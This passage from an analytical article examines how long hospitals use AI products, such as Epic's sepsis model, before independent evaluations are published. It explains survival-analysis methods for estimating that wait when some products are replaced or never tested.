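The median also depends on how papers that mention only "ChatGPT" are treated. The main analysis counted them as tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave a median of 10.45. Guessing the version from the test date lowered it to 9.01, leaving out every paper with such a mention lowered it to 7.49, and assuming that the authors had always used the best model then available in ChatGPT, including in paid versions, lowered it to 2.21.

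Gringras and Salahshoor could check 189 of these papers against their full text. The model tested was stronger than GPT-3.5 Turbo in 119 of them and weaker in none, so the main analysis was too harsh on many papers. But the most generous assumption is too lenient, because some researchers used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 well after GPT-4o came out.

The two measurements together make it likely that medical researchers are falling further behind the available models. Neither confirms the other's numbers, because they cover different fields and one measures age at publication while the other measures capability on the test date.

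### What authors should report

Much of this uncertainty would disappear if authors reported the exact version they tested and the date they tested it. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers published in leading journals between November 2022 and June 2024. In that audit, 96.9 percent of the papers named a version, so some of the trials that left the version out of their abstracts may have given it in the full text. Only 50.9 percent gave the test date. In Gringras and Salahshoor's own, broader sample, 28 percent of medical papers gave a test date, compared with 5 percent of coding papers, and the overall rate did not clearly improve over the years.

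Dates matter because a model can change without changing its name. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, criticises a review of language models in mental health for combining results from different versions of GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent between its March and June 2023 versions. Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026), in *Authors’ Reply*, agree that one label can cover models that behave differently, but respond that treatments in a medical review are rarely identical and that they recorded the version and test date wherever the original studies gave them. This is a reasonable defence of their review, but the version tested remains unknown for studies that gave neither.

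Readers of abstracts often can't tell that a result is about one specific model. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 percent of abstracts present their conclusions as applying to AI in general, and this became more common over time. A doctor who reads that "AI" failed at a task may not learn that the researchers tested a small model from two years earlier.

They propose a 13-item checklist and suggest that journals reject a paper without review if it doesn't give the exact model version, the level of capability it claims to represent and, where relevant, whether the model's reasoning mode was on. A missing test date isn't among these grounds for rejection, although it is in a companion document to the checklist. The companion's rule seems better for measuring delays, since missing dates are the main reason their median is so uncertain. The PubMed team asks researchers to report at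 least the version, access date and settings of the model used in a trial. It also suggests designing trials so that researchers can replace the model partway through, which would keep the results current but make it harder to tell which model produced them.

A study of an old model can still be correct and useful. Nelson and Wright value the GPT-4 guideline study because it documents particular failures that later systems must avoid. And if a hospital's software still runs on GPT-4o, a careful test of GPT-4o is more useful to the hospital than a test of a newer model that none of its staff use.

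### Why model age can fall while the gap grows

Neither team recorded whether or when the models in its sample were deployed. In many cases there was no deployment to record. Of the 4,609 studies that Chen and colleagues identified, 77 percent used simulated scenarios or exam-style questions rather than data from real patients.

When a study tests the same model that a hospital uses, the two measures have a simple relationship:

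model age at publication = time from release to deployment + the gap

Calculating the gap therefore requires both a model's age at publication and how quickly hospitals adopted it. The table gives three hypothetical models, with times in months.

| Model | Release to deployment | The gap | Model age at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| B | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| C | 24 | −2 | 22 |

The study of B appeared sooner after the model's release than the study of A did, so model age at publication fell from 24 months to 18. But hospitals adopted B almost at once, so the gap between adoption and publication grew from 6 months to 16. Someone tracking only model age would conclude that the evidence was catching up, even though patients were exposed to an untested model for ten months longer.

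The reverse happened between B and C. Model age rose from 18 months to 22, but hospitals waited two years before using C, so the study came out two months before they started.

The rise from 1.33 to 6.08 quarters is therefore not enough to show that the gap has grown, because hospitals may have become slower to adopt new models. If they adopted them at the same speed throughout, or faster, the gap has grown. If they took longer to adopt them, the gap grew by less than the lag did, or shrank if the adoption delay increased by more than the lag. Model age is also an unreliable measure of the gap when a vendor replaces the model inside a product, because a study of the replacement can have a low model age even though hospitals have used the product, under the same name, for years.

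Both samples also include only published papers, so they leave out every product that no researcher has tested. Suppose hospitals start using ten products, and researchers publish a study of one of them a year after its model's release. The average model age at publication is then 12 months, however long hospitals use the other nine untested.

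## Estimating the wait when some products are never evaluated

Averaging the wait for only the products that have been evaluated underestimates how long hospitals typically use an AI product before its first published evaluation, because it leaves out the products that nobody has evaluated yet. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a survival study. Their methods, known as survival or time-to-event analysis, also work for products.

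### Why the list should start from deployments

The list should contain every product of a given kind that hospitals deployed in a given period, whether or not anyone has tested it. Searching for published evaluations and then looking up each product's deployment date is easier, but it gives a biased sample.

*Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) explains the bias with deaths from COVID-19. If a researcher has records only of people who had died by 5 April 2020, someone whose symptoms began on 20 March is included only if she died in under 16 days, and someone whose symptoms began on 31 March only if she died in under five. The average time to death in this sample is therefore too short. It also seems to fall among later cases, even if the disease has not changed. Such data are called right-truncated.

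A list of papers published by December 2026 has the same fault. It can include a product deployed in December 2021 with a gap of up to five years, but one deployed in December 2025 only if the gap is a year or less. The bias grows when recent cases outnumber older ones, as they probably do for generative AI. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites work showing that such truncation can make the mean delay look up to 50 percent too short in a fast-growing epidemic with long delays.

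Statisticians can correct for part of this. But Seaman and colleagues show that statisticians need outside information or an assumed formula for the waits to estimate how many outlast the study from right-truncated data, which include only waits that ended before the study did. A list of papers doesn't show how many products nobody tested, just as records of deaths don't show how many patients recovered.

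The bias can be large. *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care* (Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues, 2025) examined 842 completed studies from a US trial registry. It measured the time from the end of data collection to publication, which is a different delay from the gap. The median was 407 days for studies that reached a journal. But of the 316 studies completed before 2021, 79.4 percent had disclosed no results in a journal or the registry within three years.

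The median time to publication also fell, from 723 days for studies completed in 2018 to 385 days for those completed in 2020. Some of the drop may be real, since the share published within three years rose from 9 to 22 percent. But the data ended in early 2024, so a paper published five years after its study was completed could be counted for a 2018 study but not for a 2020 one.

Even a study that starts from a list of products can leave some out. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) looked for peer-reviewed papers on AI products certified for sale in Europe. Among the 85 products they could follow from 2020 to 2023, the share with at least one paper rose from 39 to 81 percent. They had dropped another 13 products from the 2020 list that had been discontinued or no longer appeared in the register they used. If none of those 13 ever had a paper,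 the 2023 share for all 98 products would be 70 percent (69 of 98). These figures also include papers that were not independent evaluations, as vendors had a part in more than half of the papers that the update added.

To avoid losing products in this way, a researcher can start from an old list, such as a vendor's customer list from 2020, and find out what became of every entry.

### How a wait ends

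For each product, the researcher records the deployment date, what ended the wait, and the date it ended. If the product has a published evaluation, the wait is the time from deployment to that evaluation's publication. A product evaluated before deployment counts as evaluated from month 0.

A product that is still unevaluated at the end of the data is censored. If hospitals have used it for 18 months, its gap is longer than 18 months by an unknown amount. It would be wrong to record the gap as 18 months or to delete the product. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, measured how long scientists keep using a language model and left out models whose use was still rising. She says her lifespans are therefore lower bounds. She also found that lifespans shrank by 23 percent with each later release year. Leaving out long-lived recent models could by itself produce this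 trend, but the trend persisted when she required models to have a longer record, so it is probably not just an artefact.

The methods below assume that a censored product would be evaluated at the same pace as other products that had waited as long. This is reasonable if the product is censored only because hospitals deployed it recently. It is less reasonable if the researcher lost track of the product because its maker was failing, or if new products are now evaluated faster or slower than older ones were.

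The wait can also end when the maker replaces the version in use before anyone has tested it. *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* (Genet, Bogner and colleagues, 2023) defines a competing risk as an event that prevents the event of interest from happening. Replacement is a competing risk because, once a version is out of use, an evaluation can no longer inform how hospitals use it.

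This must happen often with language models. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, counted mentions of particular models in the abstracts of medical papers. Of 898 mentions of models that vendors had since retired, 28.5 percent were in papers published after the retirement. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was available from June 2024 to October 2025, the share was a third. In a study of gaps, a version counts as replaced untested if its only evaluation appears after its replacement. Wolfrath and colleagues could not count retired models that no paper mentioned.

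*Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) cites Siddiqui's census of 22 model retirements at three companies, with a median of 16.4 months from release to retirement. The typical lifespan is probably longer, because the census excludes models still in service (right truncation).

When a new version of a product replaces an untested one, the wait ends only if the estimate is for individual versions. If the estimate is for the product as a whole, the wait continues until someone tests any version of it.

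### Ten products, step by step

Suppose hospitals deployed ten products, each in a single version. Researchers evaluated five of them, at months 4, 9, 14, 26 and 38 after deployment. Makers replaced three others before they were evaluated, at months 12, 20 and 30. The last two had still not been evaluated when the data ended, 18 and 40 months after their deployment.

The median gap among the five evaluated products is 14 months. Someone who started from papers would report that figure, although only three of the ten products had a published evaluation within 14 months of deployment.

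The Kaplan-Meier method uses the other five products as well. At each month when an evaluation appears, it calculates the share of waiting products that did not get one, and it multiplies these shares together:

*K*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *e*ⱼ / *n*ⱼ), over all months *t*ⱼ ≤ *t*

Here *n*ⱼ is the number of products still waiting just before month *t*ⱼ, and *e*ⱼ is the number evaluated in that month. A censored product counts in *n*ⱼ until its data end and then drops out. If the researcher treats the replaced products as censored too, the result at month 38 is

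*K*(38) = 9/10 × 8/9 × 6/7 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.257

By this method, 26 percent of products are still unevaluated at month 38 and 74 percent have been evaluated.

The cumulative incidence, which statisticians estimate with the Aalen-Johansen method, treats replacement as a separate ending. It first needs the share of products that are still waiting, meaning neither evaluated nor replaced. With *r*ⱼ for the number replaced in month *t*ⱼ, this is

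*W*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − (*e*ⱼ + *r*ⱼ) / *n*ⱼ), over all months *t*ⱼ ≤ *t*

At each evaluation, the method multiplies the share still waiting just before that month, written *W*(*t*ⱼ−), by the fraction of waiting products evaluated in it. It then adds up the results:

*F*(*t*) = Σ *W*(*t*ⱼ−) × *e*ⱼ / *n*ⱼ, over all months *t*ⱼ ≤ *t*

For the ten products, this gives

*F*(38) = (1 × 1/10) + (0.9 × 1/9) + (0.7 × 1/7) + (0.48 × 1/4) + (0.24 × 1/2) = 0.54

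| Month | What happened | Waiting just before | Evaluated (Kaplan-Meier) | Evaluated (cumulative incidence) | Replaced untested (cumulative incidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Evaluated | 10 | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 9 | Evaluated | 9 | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 12 | Replaced | 8 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 14 | Evaluated | 7 | 31% | 30% | 10% |
| 18 | Data end | 6 | 31% | 30% | 10% |
| 20 | Replaced | 5 | 31% | 30% | 22% |
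| 26 | Evaluated | 4 | 49% | 42% | 22% |
| 30 | Replaced | 3 | 49% | 42% | 34% |
| 38 | Evaluated | 2 | 74% | 54% | 34% |
| 40 | Data end | 1 | 74% | 54% | 34% |

The source of the difference is easier to see if each product starts with a weight of 10 percent. When the data on one product end at month 18, its outcome is unknown, so both methods divide its weight among the five products still waiting. In the cumulative incidence, this raises each of them from 10 to 12 percent, so the later steps are larger. Kaplan-Meier also redistributes the weight of the three replaced products, as if they might still be evaluated. By month 38, one evaluation adds 26 percentage points to the Kaplan-Meier estimate.

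The two figures measure different things. The cumulative incidence estimates what happens to products. By month 38, 54 percent have been evaluated while still in use, 34 percent have been replaced without an evaluation, and 12 percent are still waiting for one. The share evaluated does not reach half until month 38, almost three times the median of 14 months among evaluated products. The cumulative incidence is the right estimate of how often hospitals get evidence about the version they are running.

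The Kaplan-Meier figure of 74 percent estimates the share of products that would have an evaluation by month 38 if makers never replaced any. *How to handle mortality when investigating length of hospital stay* works through a similar example with ten patients, and describes the equivalent assumption as an "alternative" world in which patients cannot die in hospital. The figure can be useful for judging how fast researchers work, but it assumes that they would have evaluated the replaced products at the same pace as the others. That is doubtful if makers tend to replace products that few hospitals use.

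If we also apply Kaplan-Meier to replacement, treating evaluations as censored, it gives 53 percent replaced by month 38. This and the 74 percent for evaluation add up to 127 percent, so the two figures cannot both be shares of the same ten products.

One minus the cumulative incidence is also easy to misread as the share of products still waiting. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* points out that it includes cases in which the competing event came first. In the example, it is 46 percent, but only 12 percent of products are still waiting.

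*A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* mentions a rule of thumb of considering competing-risk methods when competing events are at least as common as the event of interest. The ten products don't meet that condition, with three replacements and five evaluations, yet the two methods differ by 20 percentage points. Since the cumulative incidence takes little extra work to calculate, there is no good reason to use it only when the rule applies.

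### Comparing groups

A researcher may want to know whether one kind of product, such as sepsis alerts, gets evaluated sooner than another, such as ambient scribes. The usual measure is the hazard, the rate at which products still waiting get evaluated. The ten products waited 211 months in total and got five evaluations, so their average hazard was 2.4 evaluations per 100 product-months. A hazard ratio of 2 means that products still waiting in one group get evaluated at twice the rate of those in the other. Cox regression, the standard method for estimating this ratio, assumes that the ratio stays constant over time but allows the hazard itself to change.

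The closest precedent is Ban, Stevens and Perera (2018), *Predictors for independent external validation of cardiovascular risk clinical prediction rules*. They took 125 published formulas for estimating a person's risk of heart disease or stroke and looked for the first independent external validation of each. They counted a validation as independent only if none of its authors had written the original study, previously published with the original authors, or had another visible conflict of interest.

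Only 29 of the 125 formulas had such a validation by August 2016. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the share validated was 10.5 percent after five years, 24.3 percent after ten and 32.6 percent after fifteen, too low to calculate a median wait. Formulas from the United States were validated in this way at 4.15 times the rate of others. Formulas published with everything needed to calculate a patient's risk were validated at 2.65 times the rate of those published with incomplete information.

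These ratios don't show that better reporting causes earlier validation. With so few validations, Ban and colleagues could study only one characteristic at a time, and some go together (studies in prominent journals, for example, tended to have larger samples). They also measured the wait from a formula's publication, and many of the formulas may never have been used on patients.

Replacement makes groups of products harder to compare. Suppose researchers evaluate 2 percent of the waiting products each month in both group A and group B. Makers replace 1 percent of A's waiting products each month and 4 percent of B's. The hazard ratio for evaluation is 1, but two-thirds of A's products eventually get an evaluation and only one-third of B's do.

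This ratio of 1 is a cause-specific hazard ratio. It correctly shows that researchers are equally quick to test both groups, but it doesn't show the difference in how many products they test in time. A second hazard ratio, for replacement, would explain that difference. The Fine-Gray model instead compares the cumulative incidence directly, and would show that B does worse. To do this, it counts replaced products as still at risk. Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen (2020) acknowledge in *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate* that many people find this unnatural. The two cause-specific ratios are clearer for explaining why evaluations are late, while the cumulative incidence curves are enough for comparing how many products are evaluated in time.

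### What ten or twenty products can show

With ten products, every estimate is very uncertain. The estimate that 54 percent are evaluated by month 38 has an approximate 95 percent confidence interval of 19 to 79 percent. With twenty products and the same pattern of endings, the interval would still run from 29 to 73 percent.

The curve is least certain in its later part, where few products are left. *Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials* gives a formula for the effective sample size at a given time: the number still waiting after an event, divided by the Kaplan-Meier estimate of the share still waiting. At month 38, one product is still waiting and the estimated share is 0.257, so the effective sample size is 1/0.257, or about four. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is therefore about as precise as one from four products with complete records. According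 to the same paper, Greenwood's formula, which much statistical software uses to calculate confidence intervals for the curve, understates the uncertainty.

The confidence limits usually drawn around a curve apply to each month separately, so a graph can also look more certain than it is. In a simulation with 200 subjects, *Confidence bands in survival analysis* found that the true curve fell outside such 95 percent limits at some point in 61.2 percent of runs.

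Hazard ratios depend mainly on the number of evaluations, not the number of products. A rough 95 percent interval comes from dividing and multiplying the estimate by

exp(1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*))

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of evaluations in the two groups. Ban and colleagues had 20 validations of US formulas and 9 of others. For their ratio of 4.15, this rule gives an interval of 1.89 to 9.11, almost exactly the 1.89 to 9.13 that they reported.

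If the five evaluations in the example were split three to two between groups, an estimated ratio of 2 would have an interval from 0.3 to 12. Twenty products, with five evaluations in each group, would narrow the interval to between 0.6 and 7, but it would still include 1, so we couldn't tell which group is faster. Ruling out a ratio of 1 when the estimate is 2 takes about 32 evaluations. If half of all products are evaluated, that requires a list of more than 60 products.

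### Checking whether the result holds up

In a short list, a single product can change the result a lot, so the researcher should repeat the calculation with other defensible choices. The table shows how three such changes, each made separately, would affect the ten-product result.

| Change | Evaluated by month 40 (cumulative incidence) |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| The evaluation at month 9 does not count, and that product was still waiting at month 36 | 49% |
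| Hospitals deployed the product evaluated at month 38 three months earlier | 42% |
| The product evaluated at month 4 is left out | 49% |

The first change is to what counts as an evaluation. For example, the study at month 9 might not count if an employee of the maker co-wrote it. In Ban and colleagues' work, four formulas had been validated only by people who had previously published with the original authors. Counting these would have raised the number of validated formulas from 29 to 33. A researcher can also rerun the analysis with the wait ending at a preprint or a multi-site study.

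Start dates are often known only to within a range, which statisticians call interval censoring. Charniga and colleagues advise against using the midpoint of the range, since this can bias the result, and recommend methods that use the whole range. For a short list, it is simpler to run the analysis twice, once with the earliest plausible dates and once with the latest. *Results Reporting and Registry-Linked Publications Among Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation Studies* did this for its main outcome when the registry gave incomplete completion dates. Moving all ten start dates by the same amount only shifts the curve, but moving one can change the order of events. In the table, a three-month error in one product's start date moves its evaluation to month 41, which lowers the result by 12 percentage points.

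Famous products attract researchers, so the best-known case may not resemble the rest. Ban and colleagues repeated their comparison of countries after removing 26 formulas from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running US project. The ratio for US formulas fell from 4.15 to 2.46 (interval 0.92 to 6.61), so most of the apparent American advantage may have come from Framingham. For hospital AI, the obvious product to leave out in such a check is Epic's sepsis model.

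In the example, leaving out one product or disallowing one evaluation is enough to keep the share evaluated below half, so the median wait is undefined. A result this sensitive to single cases is better reported as a range, such as "between 42 and 54 percent by month 40", alongside the confidence interval.

### Studies of AI products so far

No published study appears to have used these methods to estimate the time from an AI product's deployment to its first independent evaluation, though researchers have used them to study recalls of AI products.

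*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) followed 950 AI devices from the date the FDA cleared them. Sixty, or 6.3 percent, had been recalled by November 2024. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the share recalled within five years of clearance was 8.2 percent. It is higher because many devices had been on the market for much less than five years and could still be recalled.

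Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, estimated hazard ratios for recall among 903 devices. They censored every device without a recall at the end of the study, in August 2024. A device that its maker had stopped selling in 2020 would therefore count as still at risk four years later, although withdrawal from sale could be treated as a competing event, like replacement. Their results also show that estimates can be imprecise even with many devices if the event is rare, as there were only 43 recalls. Devices missing information about a clinical study had an estimated 1.39 times the hazard of devices with such a study, but the interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52.

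## The wait for evidence on sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. It accounts for about 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States. Dutta and colleagues cite research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4 percent rise in mortality. Doctors often can't tell early on whether a patient has sepsis, so many hospitals use software that checks every patient's record and warns staff. The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-documented example. Researchers have tested both of its versions at several hospitals, which makes it possible to measure the wait for evidence on each.

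### Version 1

Epic built version 1 of its sepsis model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The release date is usually given as 2018, but Bennett and colleagues report that University of Colorado Health licensed the model in 2017 and tested it on data from June of that year onwards. Hundreds of US hospitals later adopted it.

In June 2021, a University of Michigan team published the first peer-reviewed validation of Epic's sepsis model by people outside the company. It covered 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's medical center, 2,552 of them with sepsis, and the AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843 (12 percent) involved sepsis. The model therefore caught a third of the sepsis cases.

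Staff had already spotted most of those 843 patients. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time, so a hospital would have had to follow up about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would want a higher one. It also said that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and that the alert would probably have identified the 183 patients.

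The point about the threshold is weak. A score of 6 is within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of the cases and would have missed even more. The AUROC would have stayed the same. The 183 patients are a better argument for the model, since some of them might have benefited, but finding them would have taken a lot of work.

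### Why Epic and Michigan got different results

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, gave a more convincing explanation in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and billing practices vary between hospitals. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said Epic and the researchers had defined sepsis and its timing differently, and that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong.

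The timing can change the result completely. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, calculated version 1's accuracy in three ways on the same 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
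| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis, so it is weak evidence of how well the model predicts sepsis. The last row matters most to a doctor who hasn't yet suspected sepsis, and there the model did no better than chance. In 85 percent of sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal definition. Version 1 used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so a high score could mean only that a doctor had already acted. Part of the drop may also be because the model has less data early in a stay.

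Bennett and colleagues had reported a sign of this problem in their 2019 preprint. At the Colorado hospitals, the score reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after the patient's first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. But the score's AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the hospitals' existing warning score, which would have looked encouraging on its own. Kamran and colleagues published their analysis five years later.

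### Other hospitals' results for version 1

Other hospitals had results similar to Michigan's. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a 2023 study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine other hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other conditions in very sick patients.

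Patel and colleagues got the figures for each hospital from the researchers. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so every hospital fell below Epic's range. The two lowest values came from the two hospitals where about 12 percent of patients had sepsis, and the two highest came from hospitals where less than 5 percent did.

Patel and colleagues' meta-analysis estimated a pooled AUROC of 0.65 (confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). This estimate rests on less evidence than the total of 922,754 patients suggests. Nine of the eleven sites come from the nine-hospital study, and the other two are both the University of Michigan in overlapping periods, so the meta-analysis probably counts many of the same patients twice. The double counting hardly affects the estimate, because a simple average of the sites is 0.65 with or without the 2021 study. The meta-analysis also leaves out some better results.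 *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) cites outside tests of version 1 with AUROCs of up to 0.83.

Still, most of the evidence indicates that version 1 was considerably less accurate at other hospitals than Epic's figures suggested. The meta-analysis came out in March 2026, more than three years after Epic released a replacement.

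### Version 2

Epic released version 2 in November 2022. It trained this version on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires signs of organ failure around the time of a suspected infection, and reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86.

The earliest outside validation that Tuttle and colleagues list is by Currey and Tarabichi, researchers at MetroHealth, a public health system in Cleveland. It appeared in July 2025 and covered 35,076 emergency visits, and the AUROC was 0.90.

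The first multi-site validation, by Wong and colleagues, followed in February 2026 and covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including MetroHealth. To make the sites comparable, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of the sepsis cases in the analysis. The last column below adjusts the 60 percent figure for cases they had to leave out.

| Health system | AUROC | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | High scores per correct one (sepsis within 12 hours) | Share of all sepsis cases caught |
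|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 35 | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 26 | 51% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 25% | 22 | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 21 | 48% |

Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, because those scores are unreliable. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. No model can give much warning of sepsis that a patient already has on arrival, but hospitals should know that version 2 won't catch these cases.

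The vendor's figures were much closer to the outside results this time. Version 2 also kept most of its accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90, when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. False alarms were still common. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower share of correct alerts than Oregon, because fewer of its patients had sepsis.

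Even for version 2, measured performance depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues tested it on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham using three standard definitions. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, and 0.85 under the one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to track cases. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, although the patients and scores were the same.

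The mix of patients also affects the AUROC. About two-thirds of the encounters in that study were emergency visits that ended without admission, and few of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 across all encounters. The overall figure is higher partly because it is easy to tell a sick patient from one with a minor injury.

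All four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues first trained the model on their own patients, as did Mass General Brigham, so their results may overstate how well version 2 works at a hospital that uses it as Epic ships it. Tuttle and colleagues reported a test of the untuned model in a June 2026 preprint.

### Counting patients or counting scores

Tuttle and colleagues analysed version 2's scores from 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals, where it was running silently. When they counted each patient once, the AUROC was 0.86 and 14.5 percent of alerts were correct. When they checked the same scores hour by hour, the AUROC was 0.62 and only 4 percent of alerts were correct.

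Version 2 produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for a week gets hundreds. Suppose two patients each have a high score at 20 hourly checks. One develops sepsis on her third day, and four of her high scores come in the eight hours before onset. The other never develops sepsis.

| Method | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each patient once | 1 | 1 | 50% |
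| Count each hourly check | 4 | 36 | 10% |

The first method leaves out the 16 early false alarms for the patient who later developed sepsis and counts the other patient's 20 false alarms as one.

The AUROC falls for a different reason. For the per-patient AUROC, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. But patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it, so most of them had little time to get a high score. The hourly method tests how well the score separates patients who will develop sepsis in the next eight hours from the others still in hospital at that hour. By the second day, most of the patients who were obviously fine have gone home, and those who remain are harder to tell apart.

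The 0.62 figure may be unusually low. Wong and colleagues also counted individual scores, and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours. Both studies used tuned models and appear to have pooled scores from all hours, which gives a model credit for ranking a newly arrived patient with an infection above a stable patient on day five. Comparing patients hour by hour is a harder test because it removes that advantage.

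The better method depends on how the hospital uses the model. If it uses the model once per patient, for example to put patients on a watch list, counting patients is reasonable. If a nurse has to respond every time the alert fires, counting scores better reflects the nurse's workload and how often the nurse will find no sepsis.

Most hospitals silence repeat alerts for a while, so the real workload is somewhere in between. Wong and colleagues recommend this because silencing alerts for eight hours greatly reduced their number in a simulation, although most of the remaining alerts were false. Tuttle and colleagues found that the AUROC dropped to 0.53 with an eight-hour silence. An early false alarm can silence a later correct alert, so a hospital that wants fewer interruptions should check which correct alerts it would lose.

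### How long the two waits were

The table shows the wait for each version, counted by calendar month, to three different end dates. The sources give only the year of release for version 1, so the table shows a range for that version.

| The wait ends with | Version 1, from its release in 2018 | Version 2, from its release in November 2022 | Version 2, from its first documented use in August 2023 |
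|---|---|---|---|
| First single-site validation | 30 to 41 months | 32 months | 23 months |
| First multi-site validation | 52 to 63 months | 39 months | 30 months |
| First randomised trial | 32 to 43 months | At least 49 months | At least 40 months |

If the 2019 preprint counted, version 1's wait would be only 2 to 13 months. The first two columns start from release because no source gives the date when a hospital first used either version routinely, so the true gaps are probably somewhat shorter. For version 2, the gap to the first single-site validation is 23 to 32 months, depending on whether any hospital used it before Oregon did in August 2023.

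Hospitals waited about as long after release for the first outside validation of version 2 as they had for version 1. Multi-site evidence came at least a year sooner for version 2, but still too late for many hospitals. Dutta and colleagues report that 78 organisations were using version 2 in May 2025, two months before the first single-site study appeared.

Long waits are not unique to Epic's adult model. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes an independent validation of an alert for children at two emergency departments. The data start in January 2021, and the paper came out in October 2025. If the alert was already on in January 2021 and nobody had published an earlier test, the wait was at least 57 months.

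### Systems that their developers studied

Some universities have built their own sepsis models and studied them from the start. Duke University Hospital put its model, Sepsis Watch, into routine use in November 2018, and the developers published an account of the rollout 20 months later, in July 2020. The University of California San Diego switched on alerts from its model, COMPOSER, in two emergency departments in December 2022. Thirteen months later, *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reported the effect on deaths.

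Johns Hopkins researchers took longer to publish the effect of their Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) on deaths. Their results appeared in July 2022, after hospitals had been using the system for at least three years.

None of these studies would end the gap under the main definition, because the people who built the systems also evaluated them. Some also had a financial interest, as the TREWS project led to the company Bayesian Health. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) was the first test of Sepsis Watch at another institution. It appeared 79 months after the launch at Duke and used data from Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio, but several of its authors worked at Duke.

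By that measure, Sepsis Watch did worse than Epic's version 1, but the comparison is unfair to Duke. For most of those 79 months, Sepsis Watch was used mainly at Duke, which had developed it and was measuring its results. Epic's model was running at hundreds of hospitals that had not helped develop it, many of which had little evidence about how it would perform on their patients.

### Do sepsis alerts save lives?

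Even a fairly inaccurate alert, such as version 1, can help if staff respond well. Two months after the Michigan study, MetroHealth published a randomised trial of the same model in its emergency department.

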